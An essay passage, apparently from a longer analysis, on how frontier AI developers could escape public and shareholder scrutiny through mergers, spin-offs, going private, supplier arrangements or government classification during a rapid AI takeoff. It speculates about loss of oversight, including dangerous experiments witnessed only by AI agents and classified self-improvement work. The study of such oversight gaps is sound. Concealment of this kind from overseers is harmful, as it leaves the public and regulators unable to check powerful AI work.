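A merger needs less cash, because the buyer can pay with its own shares. SpaceX acquired xAI that way. But if OpenAI, while private, bought Anthropic with OpenAI shares, it would have to register them with the SEC and would take on Anthropic's public shareholders. It would then have to report like a listed company without having raised money in an IPO. Regulators might also block a merger between two leading developers, unless the government decided that a single project was safer than a race.

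Anthropic could instead try to separate its research from its business. If it gave its shareholders stock in a new research company, that company would have the same public owners and duty to report. If it kept the research in a subsidiary, it would still have to include the subsidiary's financial results in its accounts. Only a sale to a few private buyers would take the research out of public view, and they would have to pay for the most valuable part of a trillion-dollar company. The research would also lose the revenue that pays for its computers. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind spent years seeking more independence from its parent, but the talks failed in 2021.

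### What the public could still see

If AI replaced staff and insiders gained power as a result, fewer people could leak information or report wrongdoing. Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's agents and their message board comes from researchers who described it. Whistleblower laws protect employees, so they wouldn't help if the only witnesses to a dangerous experiment were AI agents. A listed company would still have to publish its accounts, but its directors might know less about its research.

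Depending on partners can make a private company's finances more visible. The public knows how much OpenAI spends with Microsoft because Microsoft is listed and published the figure in its quarterly report. If OpenAI spread its spending across more suppliers, each payment would be harder to pick out from the supplier's total revenue.

A company that went private would eventually stop publishing reports. But insiders who take a US company private must first file a document giving their reasons and explaining why they consider the price fair, which could be very revealing during a takeoff. If a much larger listed company bought the company instead, its results might take up only a few lines in the new owner's accounts.

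Government control could hide more from shareholders than control by founders or business partners. As of early November, the Trump administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing models before release, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). An SEC rule also requires companies to leave classified information out of their filings, however important it is to investors. In January 2025, for example, the military supplier Lockheed Martin reported about $1.7 billion in quarterly losses on classified programmes without saying what it was building. If the government classified a developer's work on self-improvement, shareholders might see its research spending double without being allowed to know why.
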